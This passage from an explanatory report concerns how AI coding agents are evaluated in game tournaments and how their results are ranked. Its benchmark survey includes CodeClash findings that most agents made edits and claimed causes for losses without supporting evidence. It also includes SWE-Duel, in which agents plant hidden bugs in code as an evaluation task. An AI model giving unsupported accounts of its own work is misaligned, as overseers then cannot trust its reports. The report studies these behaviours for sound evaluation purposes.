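Finally, the agent should supply ablations as working programs. For BayesianForgiver, one ablation would be the same strategy without the 2.5σ term. The organisers should run these themselves against the held-out opponents. This multiplies the number of matches, but it means they don't have to rely on the agent's own report of which part mattered.

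### An illustration: a Prisoner's Dilemma task

The specification below illustrates how these choices could fit together. It is untested, and the exact numbers matter less than the reasons for them.

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| The agent sees | A frozen copy of 272 public strategies, with code; no web access |
| Withheld | 60 unpublished strategies: 40 trained by computer, 20 written by people |
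| Noise | 0% and 5% in development; 0%, 1% and 5% in the final test |
| Match lengths | 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 turns in development; five new lengths in the final test |
| Repetitions | 250 for each opponent, length and noise level |
| Budget | 12 hours on eight processor cores, with a fixed spending limit |
| Runs | 10, each from scratch |

Knight and colleagues assembled the 272 visible strategies from the Axelrod library and the surviving programs of Axelrod's second tournament. Hiding some of these would achieve little, because a model may remember them from training. The withheld strategies therefore have to be new.

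The software published with *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) could produce the 40 trained strategies in the held-out set. It starts with 40 candidate strategies, keeps the best 10 in each generation, and fills the remaining places with altered copies, for 500 generations by default. Strategies that it trains for a high score tend to cooperate and not defect first. A held-out set made only of those would be too cooperative, so half of the 40 should instead be trained to outscore their opponents, which the software also supports. The 20 strategies written by people would add behaviour that this kind of training is unlikely to produce.

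Entries would follow the rules that Harper and colleagues used. A strategy has no information about how long the match will last, keeps no data from earlier matches, and can't identify or inspect its opponent.

The setup includes a 1% noise level because a strategy can suit one level and not another. In tests by Harper and colleagues, a hand-designed strategy called DBS won about three quarters of the tournaments with 5% noise but did not win at 1%. The match lengths used in development are those of Axelrod's second tournament, one of which Knight and colleagues inferred from the reported average. The new lengths would come from Axelrod's original rule, which gives each match a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move and a median length of 200 turns. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), which also ran tournaments between strategies written by language models, used matches of 1,000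 rounds and sometimes 10% noise. Matches that long would hide much of what distinguishes a strategy like BayesianForgiver, whose uncertainty term matters mostly in the first few dozen rounds.

With these settings, each entry plays 60 × 5 × 3 × 250 = 225,000 final matches. In the noisy tournaments of Harper and colleagues, the average score of DBS had a standard deviation of 0.025 points per turn across tournaments. Averaging 250 repetitions would reduce that to about 0.0016, so a difference of 0.01 between two entries should be clearly visible.

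The controls are Generous Tit for Tat and a strategy that looks up its next move in a table. Both are tuned on the visible opponents with the same processors and the same 12 hours. The controls, ablations and agent's entry play the withheld opponents, not each other, so no candidate's score depends on which others took part.

A run succeeds if its entry meets three conditions:

- It beats tuned Generous Tit for Tat by at least 0.01 points per turn, averaged over the three noise levels, and does not fall more than 0.01 behind at any of them.
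- It beats the version without its new component by the same margin.
- A reviewer who hasn't seen the scores finds nothing in the visible library that already does what the agent claims is new.

Beating the lookup table as well would count as a strong success, since trained strategies of this general kind took the top eleven places in Harper and colleagues' noise-free tournament. A lead as small as BayesianForgiver's 0.0006 points over Tit for Tat would not count. The organisers would report the scores of all ten runs and how many succeeded.

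They could then publish the withheld strategies so that others can check the results, but they would need to make new ones before testing another agent.

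## How do match results become a ranking?

A round robin produces a table with a result for every pair of entries. To rank the entries, the organisers must reduce each one's row to a single number, and every way of doing this discards information. The same matches can therefore produce different winners under different rules. The choice of rule also affects what an agent builds, because the agent will tune its entry to the rule it expects.

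### Average score and matches won

The simplest rule is to rank entries by average score, which is an entry's points divided by the turns it played. Another is to rank them by the share of matches they won, regardless of the margin.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma these can disagree completely. Take a field of Tit for Tat, Defector and Grudger, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. With 200 rounds per match, the results are:

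| | Against Tit for Tat | Against Grudger | Against Defector | Total | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | n/a | 600 | 199 | 799 | 0 of 2 |
| Grudger | 600 | n/a | 199 | 799 | 0 of 2 |
| Defector | 204 | 204 | n/a | 408 | 2 of 2 |

Defector wins both its matches by five points but scores about half as much as the others. Tit for Tat can't win a match, because it never outscores its opponent. Average score suits this game better than counting wins, since the players are trying to earn points, not to outscore each other.

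But average score rewards an entry for exploiting weak opponents. If a fourth entry always cooperates, Defector scores 1,000 points against it and finishes first with 1,408, just ahead of Tit for Tat and Grudger with 1,399 each.

The share of matches won also depends on what counts as a match, because combining many games into one match can turn a small advantage into a high win rate. In CodeClash, Yang and colleagues used 1,000 simulations to decide a round and 15 rounds to decide a tournament, and they reported the share of tournaments won. A program that wins 51% of simulations would win about 73% of rounds and, if neither side changed its code, about 98% of tournaments.

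### Elo and Bradley-Terry

Elo ratings come from chess. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The two highest-rated models in CodeClash had ratings of 1389 and 1360. With this 29-point gap, the higher-rated model's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−29/400)), or about 54%. The chance is 64% with a 100-point gap and 91% with a 400-point gap.

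Chess organisations update ratings after each game. A player's rating changes by K × (result − predicted chance of winning), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is often 16 or 32. With K = 32, the model rated 1389 would gain about 15 points by beating the other model and lose about 17 by losing to it. Recent games affect the rating most, which makes sense for people because their skill changes. A finished program doesn't change, so the order of its matches shouldn't affect its rating.

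Yang and colleagues therefore fitted all the results at once, using the Bradley-Terry model. This gives each entry a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines the chance of winning through the same curve as Elo. The fit is by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the observed results as probable as possible:

maximise Σ w_AB × ln P(A beats B)

Here w_AB is the number of times A beat B, and the sum covers every pair in both directions. If A wins 54 of 100 matches against B and there are no other entries, the best fit gives A a 54% chance, or a lead of 28 Elo points. (Adding the same number to every rating changes nothing, so Yang and colleagues fixed the average at 1200.)

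With more entries, it may be impossible to match every pair's results exactly. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove that the best fit instead makes each entry's predicted total wins equal its actual total. So when every pair plays equally often, Elo ranks the entries in the same order as their win rates. Elo is more useful when the schedule is uneven, because it accounts for the strength of each entry's opponents. The same fit can turn reviewers' preferences between pairs of papers or answers into ratings.

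Elo therefore has the same drawback in the Prisoner's Dilemma as counting wins, because it would put Defector first in the three-entry field. Defector would have no finite rating, since raising the rating of an entry that has won every match always improves the fit.

### TrueSkill

Elo compares two players at a time. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel) describes a rating system for Microsoft's online games that handles any number of players. The system represents each player's skill by a best estimate, the mean μ, and an uncertainty, the standard deviation σ. It assumes that a player's performance in a game varies randomly around their skill, and that players finish in order of performance. Two players draw if their performances are within a set margin of each other.

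Both numbers change after every game. A surprising result moves the mean a long way, and σ usually shrinks as results accumulate. New players start with a mean of 25 and a σ of 8.3. The leaderboard shows the mean minus 3σ, which starts at zero, so a few lucky games aren't enough to reach the top. For example, a newcomer with a mean of 30 and a σ of 4 would score 18 and rank below an established player with a mean of 27 and a σ of 1, who would score 24. This would suit a tournament that accepts new entries at any time.

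In tests on eight-player games of Halo 2, TrueSkill was slightly more accurate than a version of Elo adapted to more than two players. It predicted the wrong order for 30.8% of comparisons, against 32.1% for Elo. It also seemed to need fewer games to rate players, since the ratings of two top players settled after about ten games, but two players are too few to be sure. Yang and colleagues used TrueSkill for tournaments in which six programs fought at once.

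### Why close ranks often mean nothing

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a rating depends on luck. The organisers draw a new set of results at random from the real ones, with replacement, so some matches appear more than once and others not at all. They then fit the ratings again, and repeat both steps perhaps 1,000 times. The range that holds the middle 95% of an entry's ratings is its 95% interval.

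The resampling should use independent units. In CodeClash, the agents carry their code from one round to the next, so a model that wins one round is likely to win the next. Yang and colleagues therefore resampled whole tournaments. Resampling single rounds would have made the ratings look more precise than they were.

The two ratings above, with their standard errors, were 1389 ± 18 and 1360 ± 17. The standard error of the difference is about 25 points, so the 29-point lead is weak evidence that the first model is better. The leader came first in 90% of the resampled sets, and in 84% of the sets that Yang and colleagues simulated from the fitted ratings. They also report that 98% of pairs kept their order, but most pairs of the eight models had ratings so far apart that their order would be hard to reverse.

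Separating close entries takes a lot of matches. If A really has a 54% chance of beating B, they need to play about 550 times before A's expected lead is large enough to rule out equal strength at the usual 95% level. Each pair in CodeClash played 60 tournaments. (The fit also uses results against other opponents, which helps.)

A list of ranks doesn't show this uncertainty, but organisers could publish the range of ranks each entry took across the resampled sets. That range covers only luck within the matches. A rerun with different entrants, as with Axelrod's tournament, could also change the order.

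### Cycles and duplicates

Giving each entry a single rating also assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to the next. Under Elo, if A's odds of beating B are 2 to 1 and B's odds of beating C are 3 to 1, then A's odds of beating C are 6 to 1. But real entries can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one of its opponents and loses to the other, so all three win 50% of their matches and get the same Elo rating. Elo then predicts that paper has a 50% chance against rock, even though paper always wins.

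Balduzzi and colleagues found a less tidy cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat another version 70% of the time. The second version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended version of Elo, which gives each entry extra numbers to describe cycles, predicted the right favourite in all three. The extra numbers help predict matches, but they don't determine which program should rank first.

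Cycles also make rankings sensitive to duplicates. Suppose someone adds a second copy of scissors to a tournament of rock, paper and scissors. Rock now beats two of its three opponents, so its win share rises from 50% to 67% and it ranks first, although it plays exactly as before. Paper now loses to two of its three opponents and drops to 33%. Each copy of scissors stays at 50% if a match between the copies counts as half a win for each.

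The Prisoner's Dilemma example also contained a duplicate, because Grudger and Tit for Tat always make the same moves in that field. Without Grudger, Tit for Tat would have played only Defector and lost 199 to 204. With Grudger there, Tit for Tat had another strategy to cooperate with and finished far ahead of Defector on points.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated a series of language models, each built to get the highest Elo rating on a fixed set of prompts. The models increasingly specialised in the skills the prompts tested most often. An agent that improves its entry by trial and error against a field full of similar strategies has the same incentive to specialise in beating them.

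### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of duplicates. It is based on a game in which two managers each choose an entry to play a match, without knowing the other's choice. Each may choose at random, using any probabilities they like. At a Nash equilibrium, neither manager can do better by changing only their own probabilities. An entry's Nash average is its expected log-odds of winning against an opponent drawn with the equilibrium probabilities, so zero means an even match.

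In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. If a second copy of scissors is added, the two copies can split scissors' third in any proportion. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium that spreads the probabilities most evenly, which gives each copy a sixth. Rock still faces scissors a third of the time, so rock gains nothing from the duplicate, and all four entries tie at zero.

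When one entry beats all the others, it gets all the weight, so every other entry's rating depends only on how it does against the winner. The organisers may have run thousands of other matches that then don't affect the ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes a similar criticism of Nash averaging when agents are scored on tasks, since the ranking may depend on just a few of them. It also objects that evaluators can no longer give important tasks more weight.

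Small changes in the data can also cause large jumps in the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example of three entries in a cycle, where the first gradually gets stronger. For a while all three tie at zero. Once the first entry stops losing to the third, it takes all the weight, and the second entry suddenly drops from zero to −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% chance of winning. Bootstrapping results near that point would give the second entry very different ratings from one resample to the next.

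The method also needs a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which isn't true of points in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Organisers could use wins and losses instead, but then Defector would get all the weight in the three-entry field, despite scoring the fewest points. It isn't clear that they should remove the effect of duplicates from this game anyway. Tit for Tat does well when it has partners, so perhaps a tournament should partly measure how common cooperative strategies are.

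### Alpha-Rank and deviation ratings

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) ranks entries with a method from evolutionary biology. In the simplest version, every player in a population starts with the same entry. Occasionally one player switches to another entry at random, and the others tend to copy whichever entry scores higher in matches. The new entry either takes over the population or dies out before another appears. An entry's ranking score is the share of time the population spends using it in the long run.

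If the newcomer scores Δ more than the existing entry when they play each other, its chance of taking over a population of m players is

ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

where α sets how strongly players prefer the higher score. Suppose there are 50 players, α is 0.1, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Paper then has an 18% chance of taking over a population of rock, while scissors has almost none. An entry exactly as good as rock would have a 2% chance. The population goes from rock to paper to scissors and back, and spends a third of its time on each.

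For games where one side's gain isn't the other's loss, α-Rank is much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. The user has to choose α, and Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest raising it until the ranking stops changing. But α-Rank doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. With a second copy of scissors, under the formula, the population spends 40% of its time on rock and 20% on each of the other three entries, because paper now has two entries that can replace it and so lasts half as long. The simple version would also favour Defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it compares what two entries score against each other.

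*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rating method that is unaffected by duplicate entries and works for any number of players and any payoffs. The method starts from a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of entries at random and no player would gain by committing to one entry beforehand. An entry's rating is a player's average gain from committing to it, which is at most zero. Many such equilibria may exist, so the method selects one where players would lose as much as possible by committing to any entry.

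In one test, Marris and colleagues used a variant of rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs. Either rock or scissors could rank first by average score, depending on how many similar strategies were in the field, but the deviation ratings stayed tied. Ties are common with this method. When the team applied it to a benchmark of 18 tasks, four language models shared first place.

In the three-entry Prisoner's Dilemma field, all three entries would tie at about −1 point per match. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable in this field, and the method mixes them so that a player who commits to any of the three entries loses the same number of points. A rating can therefore be unaffected by duplicate entries and still give the same value to strategies that scored 799 and 408 points.

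### Writing entries against an equilibrium

An equilibrium can also determine which opponents a new entry has to beat. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro writes game-playing programs in a loop, starting from a pool of one program. In each iteration, the system plays all the programs in the pool against each other and works out the equilibrium mixture. The model gets the rules and either the code or summaries of the opponents in that mixture, and writes a program to beat them. The new program's score is its average result against the mixture, and in some versions the model revises the program in response. The program then joins the pool. The loop runs 20 times.

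The ranking gives the weak early programs little or no weight, so beating them adds almost nothing to a program's score. Under a simple average, a program could score well by beating them by wide margins.

Hennes and colleagues tested the resulting mixtures on rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws, against 43 programs that people had written, mostly for competitions. In this version of the game, playing at random is unbeatable on average but also wins nothing from predictable opponents. They reported the average result and the worst loss to any one opponent, in net points per match, and subtracted the second from the first:

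| How the model wrote its programs | Average | Worst loss | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| One attempt, with summaries of opponents | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| With opponents' code, revising if it lost | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| With AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |

The version that had no information about its opponents had a far better average score than AlphaEvolve, but it lost to one opponent by over 600 points, which the average doesn't show. AlphaEvolve's worst loss was the smallest, at 25.2, but that figure varied by about 20 points between runs, so AlphaEvolve may not be safer than the version in the third row.

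The programs were compared in a small form of poker with CFR+, an algorithm that plays very close to equilibrium. CFR+ didn't lose to any of the three test opponents and won 39.8 points on average. The AlphaEvolve version lost to CFR+ by 4.4 points but averaged 49.3, because it won more from an opponent that always called. An organiser would choose CFR+ as the safest entry, or the AlphaEvolve version if they expected weak opponents.

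The equilibrium could also be too narrow a target. In the rock-paper-scissors experiments, showing the model the five highest-weighted opponents generally worked better than showing it only those above a minimum weight. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program. The model would then have seen only that program and written one that beat it but did badly against others.

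## What have tournaments between AI coding agents shown?

CodeClash, the benchmark behind the ratings of 1389 and 1360, is a set of programming tournaments between language models. Yang and colleagues published it in November 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. A tournament has 15 rounds, each with two phases. In the edit phase, each agent has up to 30 turns to change its own code and can't see its opponent's. In the competition phase, the two programs play each other many times, and the game logs go into both agents' folders. An agent starts each round with no memory of earlier ones, apart from any notes it left in its folder.

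There are six games. In BattleSnake, snakes compete to survive on a grid. In Core War, programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. The others are Halite (a contest for resources), Texas hold'em poker, the tank battle RoboCode, and RobotRumble, in which teams of robots fight. Yang and colleagues entered eight models from 2025, all in the same simple harness. Every pair played ten tournaments of each game, which makes 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. These are the Elo ratings of five of the models:

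| | Overall | BattleSnake | Core War | Halite | Poker | RoboCode | RobotRumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1470 | 1641 | 1408 | 1248 | 1361 | 1423 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1339 | 1199 | 1522 | 1599 | 1409 | 1293 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1357 | 1348 | 1576 | 1277 | 1338 | 1309 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 1369 | 926 | 1185 | 1429 | 1217 | 1092 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 860 | 929 | 784 | 945 | 890 | 1057 |

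Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall but fourth in Poker. Going by the ratings, GPT-5 should beat it in about 88% of Poker tournaments and lose to it in about 93% of Core War tournaments. The overall lead depends heavily on Core War. GPT-5 has the higher average rating across the other five games, 1432 to 1382, so a different choice of games could have produced a different winner. GPT-5 mini was even less consistent, coming second in Poker and BattleSnake but last of eight models in Core War.

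CodeClash asks agents only to win, and its scores don't measure whether a program's method is new.

### What the logs showed

Yang and colleagues also studied how the agents decided what to change. They had GPT-5 read records of the agents' work and judge whether the evidence supported each round's edits, whether the agent made unsupported claims about why it had lost, and whether it tested its changes. On a sample of 100 records, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three human readers 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the question.

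Every model except the two Claude Sonnet models made edits that the evidence didn't support in more than 65% of rounds, and o3 did so in almost 80%. A typical agent read the first few lines of one log and explained the loss, though those lines didn't reach the deciding moment of the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsupported explanations in 17% of rounds overall and 46% of rounds in BattleSnake. It tested its changes in 56% of rounds, more than any other model, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only about a fifth. More than 85% of the agents' commands ran successfully, so trouble with the tools doesn't explain this.

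Yet o3 came third, close behind the leaders, so a good placing is poor evidence that an agent did careful research. The agent may instead have written a good program at the start and then made changes that did little harm. Yang and colleagues also found no correlation between win rates and habits such as how much code an agent changed per round. In a typical round, o3 added or removed 51 lines and the Claude Sonnet models more than 400.

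Reading an opponent's code didn't reliably help models win. In an extra experiment on Core War, three models could read their opponent's code from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read it in 99% of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 read it in 13% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points. With ten tournaments per pair, some of these changes could be due to chance.

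The agents also rarely recovered from a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall, but less than a third of those that followed a loss and less than 15% of those that followed five losses in a row. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can't rethink a failing strategy.

Part of the drop in win rate after a loss would happen even if the agents could adapt, because an agent that has just lost is probably facing a strong opponent. Suppose an agent wins 95% of rounds against half of its opponents and 47% against the other half. It wins 71% overall, but after a loss its chance of winning the next round against the same opponent is only about 51%, even if it plays just as well. The real drop was much larger, so the agents probably did adapt badly, though less badly than the raw figures suggest.

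### Different code, similar behaviour

One CodeClash result looks like evidence of invention. Yang and colleagues compared the text of the programs that a model had written at the same round of ten separate BattleSnake tournaments against the same opponent. The programs grew less alike as the tournaments went on. GPT-5's average similarity, for example, fell from 0.41 in round 1 to 0.16 in round 15, where 1 means identical. They describe this as substantial creativity.

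But programs can implement the same idea in different text. Tit for Tat can be one line that returns the opponent's last move, or ten lines that check for a defection and choose a response, and the two versions would score low on similarity despite playing identically. Programs with nearly identical text can also play differently. Changing a plus sign to a minus in BayesianForgiver's threshold turns a cautious strategy into an optimistic one. Programs that agents revise separately for 15 rounds will also drift apart through renamed variables, leftover code and small adjustments, even without new ideas.

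*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured code and behaviour separately, using Core War. In this game, programs called warriors compete to be the last one running. They share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. A warrior can overwrite any cell, so it can plant an instruction that crashes any opponent that executes it.

The model in this study, GPT-4.1 mini, had no tools and never saw the results of the battles, so it wasn't working as a coding agent. A search program repeatedly prompted it to write a warrior or alter an existing one, ran the battles, and kept the better warriors. The first round searched for a warrior that could beat a given starting warrior, and each later round searched for one that did well against the winners of earlier rounds. At every moment of a battle, the surviving warriors split a fixed number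 of points equally, which rewards both staying alive and eliminating others. In a duel worth 2 points, a warrior that destroys its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 points and the opponent gets 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues ran this process from 96 different starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors. They described each warrior's behaviour by its 317 scores, and its code by an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Over the rounds, warriors from separate runs became more alike in behaviour, but their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and showed up only when the researchers pooled many runs. The scores are also a rough description of behaviour, since two different tactics can beat the same opponents.

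The study also found that a warrior evolved against one opponent often fails against others. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. For 283 of these opponents, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie, but the average evolved warrior could do so against only 28% of the 294. Training against a growing list of earlier winners made the warriors more general, and one of them beat 80% of the human-written warriors.

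Digital Red Queen prompted the model to write a novel program but scored the resulting warriors only on survival. The search kept warriors that differed in how many processes they started and how much memory they used. Without this rule, it found weaker warriors. The rule produces variety within one search, but that doesn't show that a warrior differs from those people have been writing since 1984. One of the warriors that the researchers chose to display combines the standard tactics of copying itself around the memory and scattering instructions that crash opponents.

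### Against programs written by people

A tournament between models can't show how good any of them is by human standards, so Yang and colleagues also built two ladders of human-written programs, one with 58 programs for RobotRumble and one with 264 for Core War. They ranked the programs by playing each one against all the others. A model starts with the weakest program's code, plays seven rounds against each opponent, and takes its code on to the next opponent if it does well enough.

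No model completed either ladder, even though the results count only the best of five attempts.

How far the models got is less clear. According to the paper, the ranks run from weakest to strongest, and the best model was GPT-5 mini, which beat number 57 in RobotRumble and number 260 in Core War. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 43 and 205. This order is almost the reverse of how the four models on the ladder had done against each other, yet the paper describes the two orders as broadly consistent and reports a substantial remaining gap to human experts. Both statements would make sense if rank 1 were the strongest program, so it seems safest to rely only on the fact that no model finished the ladder.

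These were 2025 models. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, a different team (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer combinations of model and harness on a benchmark named AAArena. AAArena uses 12 games from past editions of a programming competition at Tsinghua University and 1,920 archived programs by human contestants. For each game, an agent can play up to 128 matches against opponents of its choice and study full replays. It can also submit up to 16 versions of its program to play the whole archive. Its result is the best rating any version reached, and the researchers report the median of three runs.

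Claude Opus 5.5, working in Claude Code, came first in six of the 12 games. None of the seven combinations came first in any of the other six. Opus 5.5 ranked second in a field of more than 300 in Dorado, a game of mining and combat. It ranked 10th in Generals and 15th in LOTA, each with about 200 opponents.

Yang, Liu and colleagues link these failures to complicated rules. An agent came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules and one of the six with the longest. But the games with longer rules also had larger archives, an average of 222 programs compared with 98, which would have made first place harder to reach anyway.

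Newer agents seem to learn more from their matches than the ones in CodeClash did. In Dorado, GLM-5.3 climbed from 41st to second. A mine in the game yields only as much as its fastest miner can dig, so sending several heroes to one mine is wasteful. The agent rose to 14th after it changed its program to spread the miners out, stop counting dead ones, and track when each mine was open. It then concentrated its upgrades on two heroes and jumped to third. Some other ideas failed badly, including a team of four heroes that dropped it to 46th, and each time it went back to its best version.

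Replays seem to matter. When the researchers told GLM-5.3 only whether it had won, it did worse in all three games they tried. The choice of opponents also mattered: practising against only the top four programs gave the worst result in each of those games. More practice helped much less. With three times the budget in four games where it had done poorly, GLM-5.3 improved in two and stayed the same in two, but still didn't come first in any.

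AAArena has no held-out opponents, because an agent's program is graded against the same archive it practised against. The archived programs also can't adapt, unlike rivals in a live competition, who keep improving. The benchmark therefore shows that an agent can overtake a fixed set of human programs when it gets a lot of feedback. Agents aren't asked to invent a new method, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether they did.

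### Agents that set each other's tasks

In *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), competing agents tested each other by hiding bugs in 15 real open-source projects.

One agent, Red, adds a new feature to a project and writes tests for it. In a fresh session, Red then plants a bug in the feature and writes secret tests that detect it. All the visible tests must still pass. Another fresh session of the same agent then has to fix the bug without any information about it, which rules out impossible tasks. The opposing agent, Blue, reviews the code without knowing that it contains a bug. Blue wins if its revised version passes every test, including the secret ones, so it can't win by deleting the feature. The agents then swap roles.

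Each participant was a model paired with a harness, and it tried to write one task for each project. If it failed to produce a valid task in five attempts, its opponent got the point. Ten participants played each other, and Gemini 3.1 Pro joined later for five matches, for a total of 1,500 turns. The ratings come from a Bradley-Terry fit to the match results, with the average set to zero.

| Participant | Rating | Won as Blue | Won as Red | Won–drawn–lost |
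|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | +2.82 | 98.7% | 11.3% | 8–1–1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mini-swe-agent | +2.46 | 88.7% | 27.3% | 8–0–2 |
| GPT-5.5, mini-swe-agent | +2.13 | 97.0% | 10.4% | 5–3–1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, mini-swe-agent | +1.82 | 90.4% | 15.6% | 5–2–2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mini-swe-agent | +1.50 | 91.9% | 18.5% | 5–1–3 |
| GLM-5.2, mini-swe-agent | +1.19 | 89.6% | 14.8% | 4–2–3 |
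| Qwen 3.7 Max, mini-swe-agent | +0.49 | 91.1% | 13.3% | 3–2–4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | −1.41 | 87.3% | 7.3% | 2–2–6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, mini-swe-agent | −2.60 | 79.3% | 6.7% | 1–2–7 |
| MiniMax M3, mini-swe-agent | −3.86 | 74.7% | 2.0% | 1–0–9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, mini-swe-agent | −4.55 | 72.0% | 2.7% | 0–1–4 |

GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, which ranked first, was the best at fixing bugs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in mini-swe-agent, which ranked second, was the best at hiding them. Their order depends on the scoring rule. GPT-5.5 led because the rating counts matches won and ignores the margin. A ranking by average score would have put Opus 4.8 first, since it won 174 of its 300 turns against the ten opponents they both faced, while GPT-5.5 won 165. Minn and colleagues treat the top six as a broad leading group because the uncertainty in their ratings is large.

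The same Opus 4.8 model came eighth when run in Claude Code, winning only 7.3% of its turns as Red. Its skill at setting tasks therefore seems to depend heavily on the harness.

That skill is also hard to measure from so few tasks. Opus 4.8's 41 wins as Red came from 15 tasks, each attempted by ten opponents. Minn and colleagues also gave every participant's tasks to one fixed solver. It failed on 4 of Opus 4.8's 15 tasks (27%), again the highest share, but the 95% interval ran from 11% to 52%. The same solver repaired all 13 of Kimi K2.7 Code's bugs, although Kimi K2.7 Code had won 18% of its turns as Red when it had a task to offer.

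The researchers hope that such contests will stay difficult as agents improve, since better agents should write harder tasks. They tested this by having three versions of GLM write tasks for the same solver from another company. The solver failed on 1 of 12 tasks by GLM-5.1, none of 13 by GLM-5.2 and 6 of 14 by GLM-5.3. This is encouraging, though the increase comes entirely from GLM-5.3. The difficulty is also limited, because an agent can't set a bug that a fresh session of itself can't fix.

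The tournament cost $2,109 in model use, of which $1,281 was spent on solving tasks and the rest on creating and checking them. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $243. The automatic grading was mostly sound. In a sample of 50 turns that Blue lost only because it failed the secret tests, Minn and colleagues found three in which Blue's repair was valid and the test was too narrow.

SWE-Duel requires something new in a limited sense, because Red has to propose a feature that the project lacks. The checks cover whether the feature works and is large enough, but not whether the idea is original, so a routine feature with a well-hidden bug is a good entry.

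### Against human finalists

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring twelve of the world's best competitive programmers to Japan each year. In the heuristic division, contestants get one open-ended optimisation problem and try to score as highly as possible. The algorithm division is closer to a closed task, because each problem requires an exact solution that a contestant either finds or doesn't.

An OpenAI model entered the heuristic division in 2025. It worked on its own for ten hours under the same rules as the human finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it late in the contest. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts his winning margin at about 9.5%.

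In 2026 OpenAI's system beat every human finalist in both divisions. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people, but the contest wasn't close. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score.

In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems in seven hours and scored the maximum of 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, which corresponds to three solved problems under the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026). No human solved problems C or E. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 in a small harness, without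 internet access. He said it couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

OpenAI sponsored the contest in both years, but the heuristic result is hard to dismiss because the final ranking is based on a proper held-out test. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the standings during the contest are provisional, and the final ranking comes from running each contestant's last submission on inputs not used for those standings. The result still covers only one problem, and the ranking doesn't measure whether a contestant's method is new.

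Experts did look at the agent's method in an earlier AtCoder contest. In that four-hour heuristic contest, held on 14 December 2025, ALE-Agent, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, beat 804 human participants. It used the models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and cost about $1,300 to run. Contestants had to plan production over 500 steps with machines that make apples and machines that make other machines. Spending on a machine early could return many times the amount spent, so the hard part was choosing the right overall plan.

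The problem's author expected contestants to compare many rough plans quickly and then refine the promising ones by simulated annealing. This old search method makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. ALE-Agent also used simulated annealing, but some of its changes rebuilt large parts of the plan at once. When it built a plan, it gave credit to machines that weren't running yet, a trick Sakana AI calls "virtual power".

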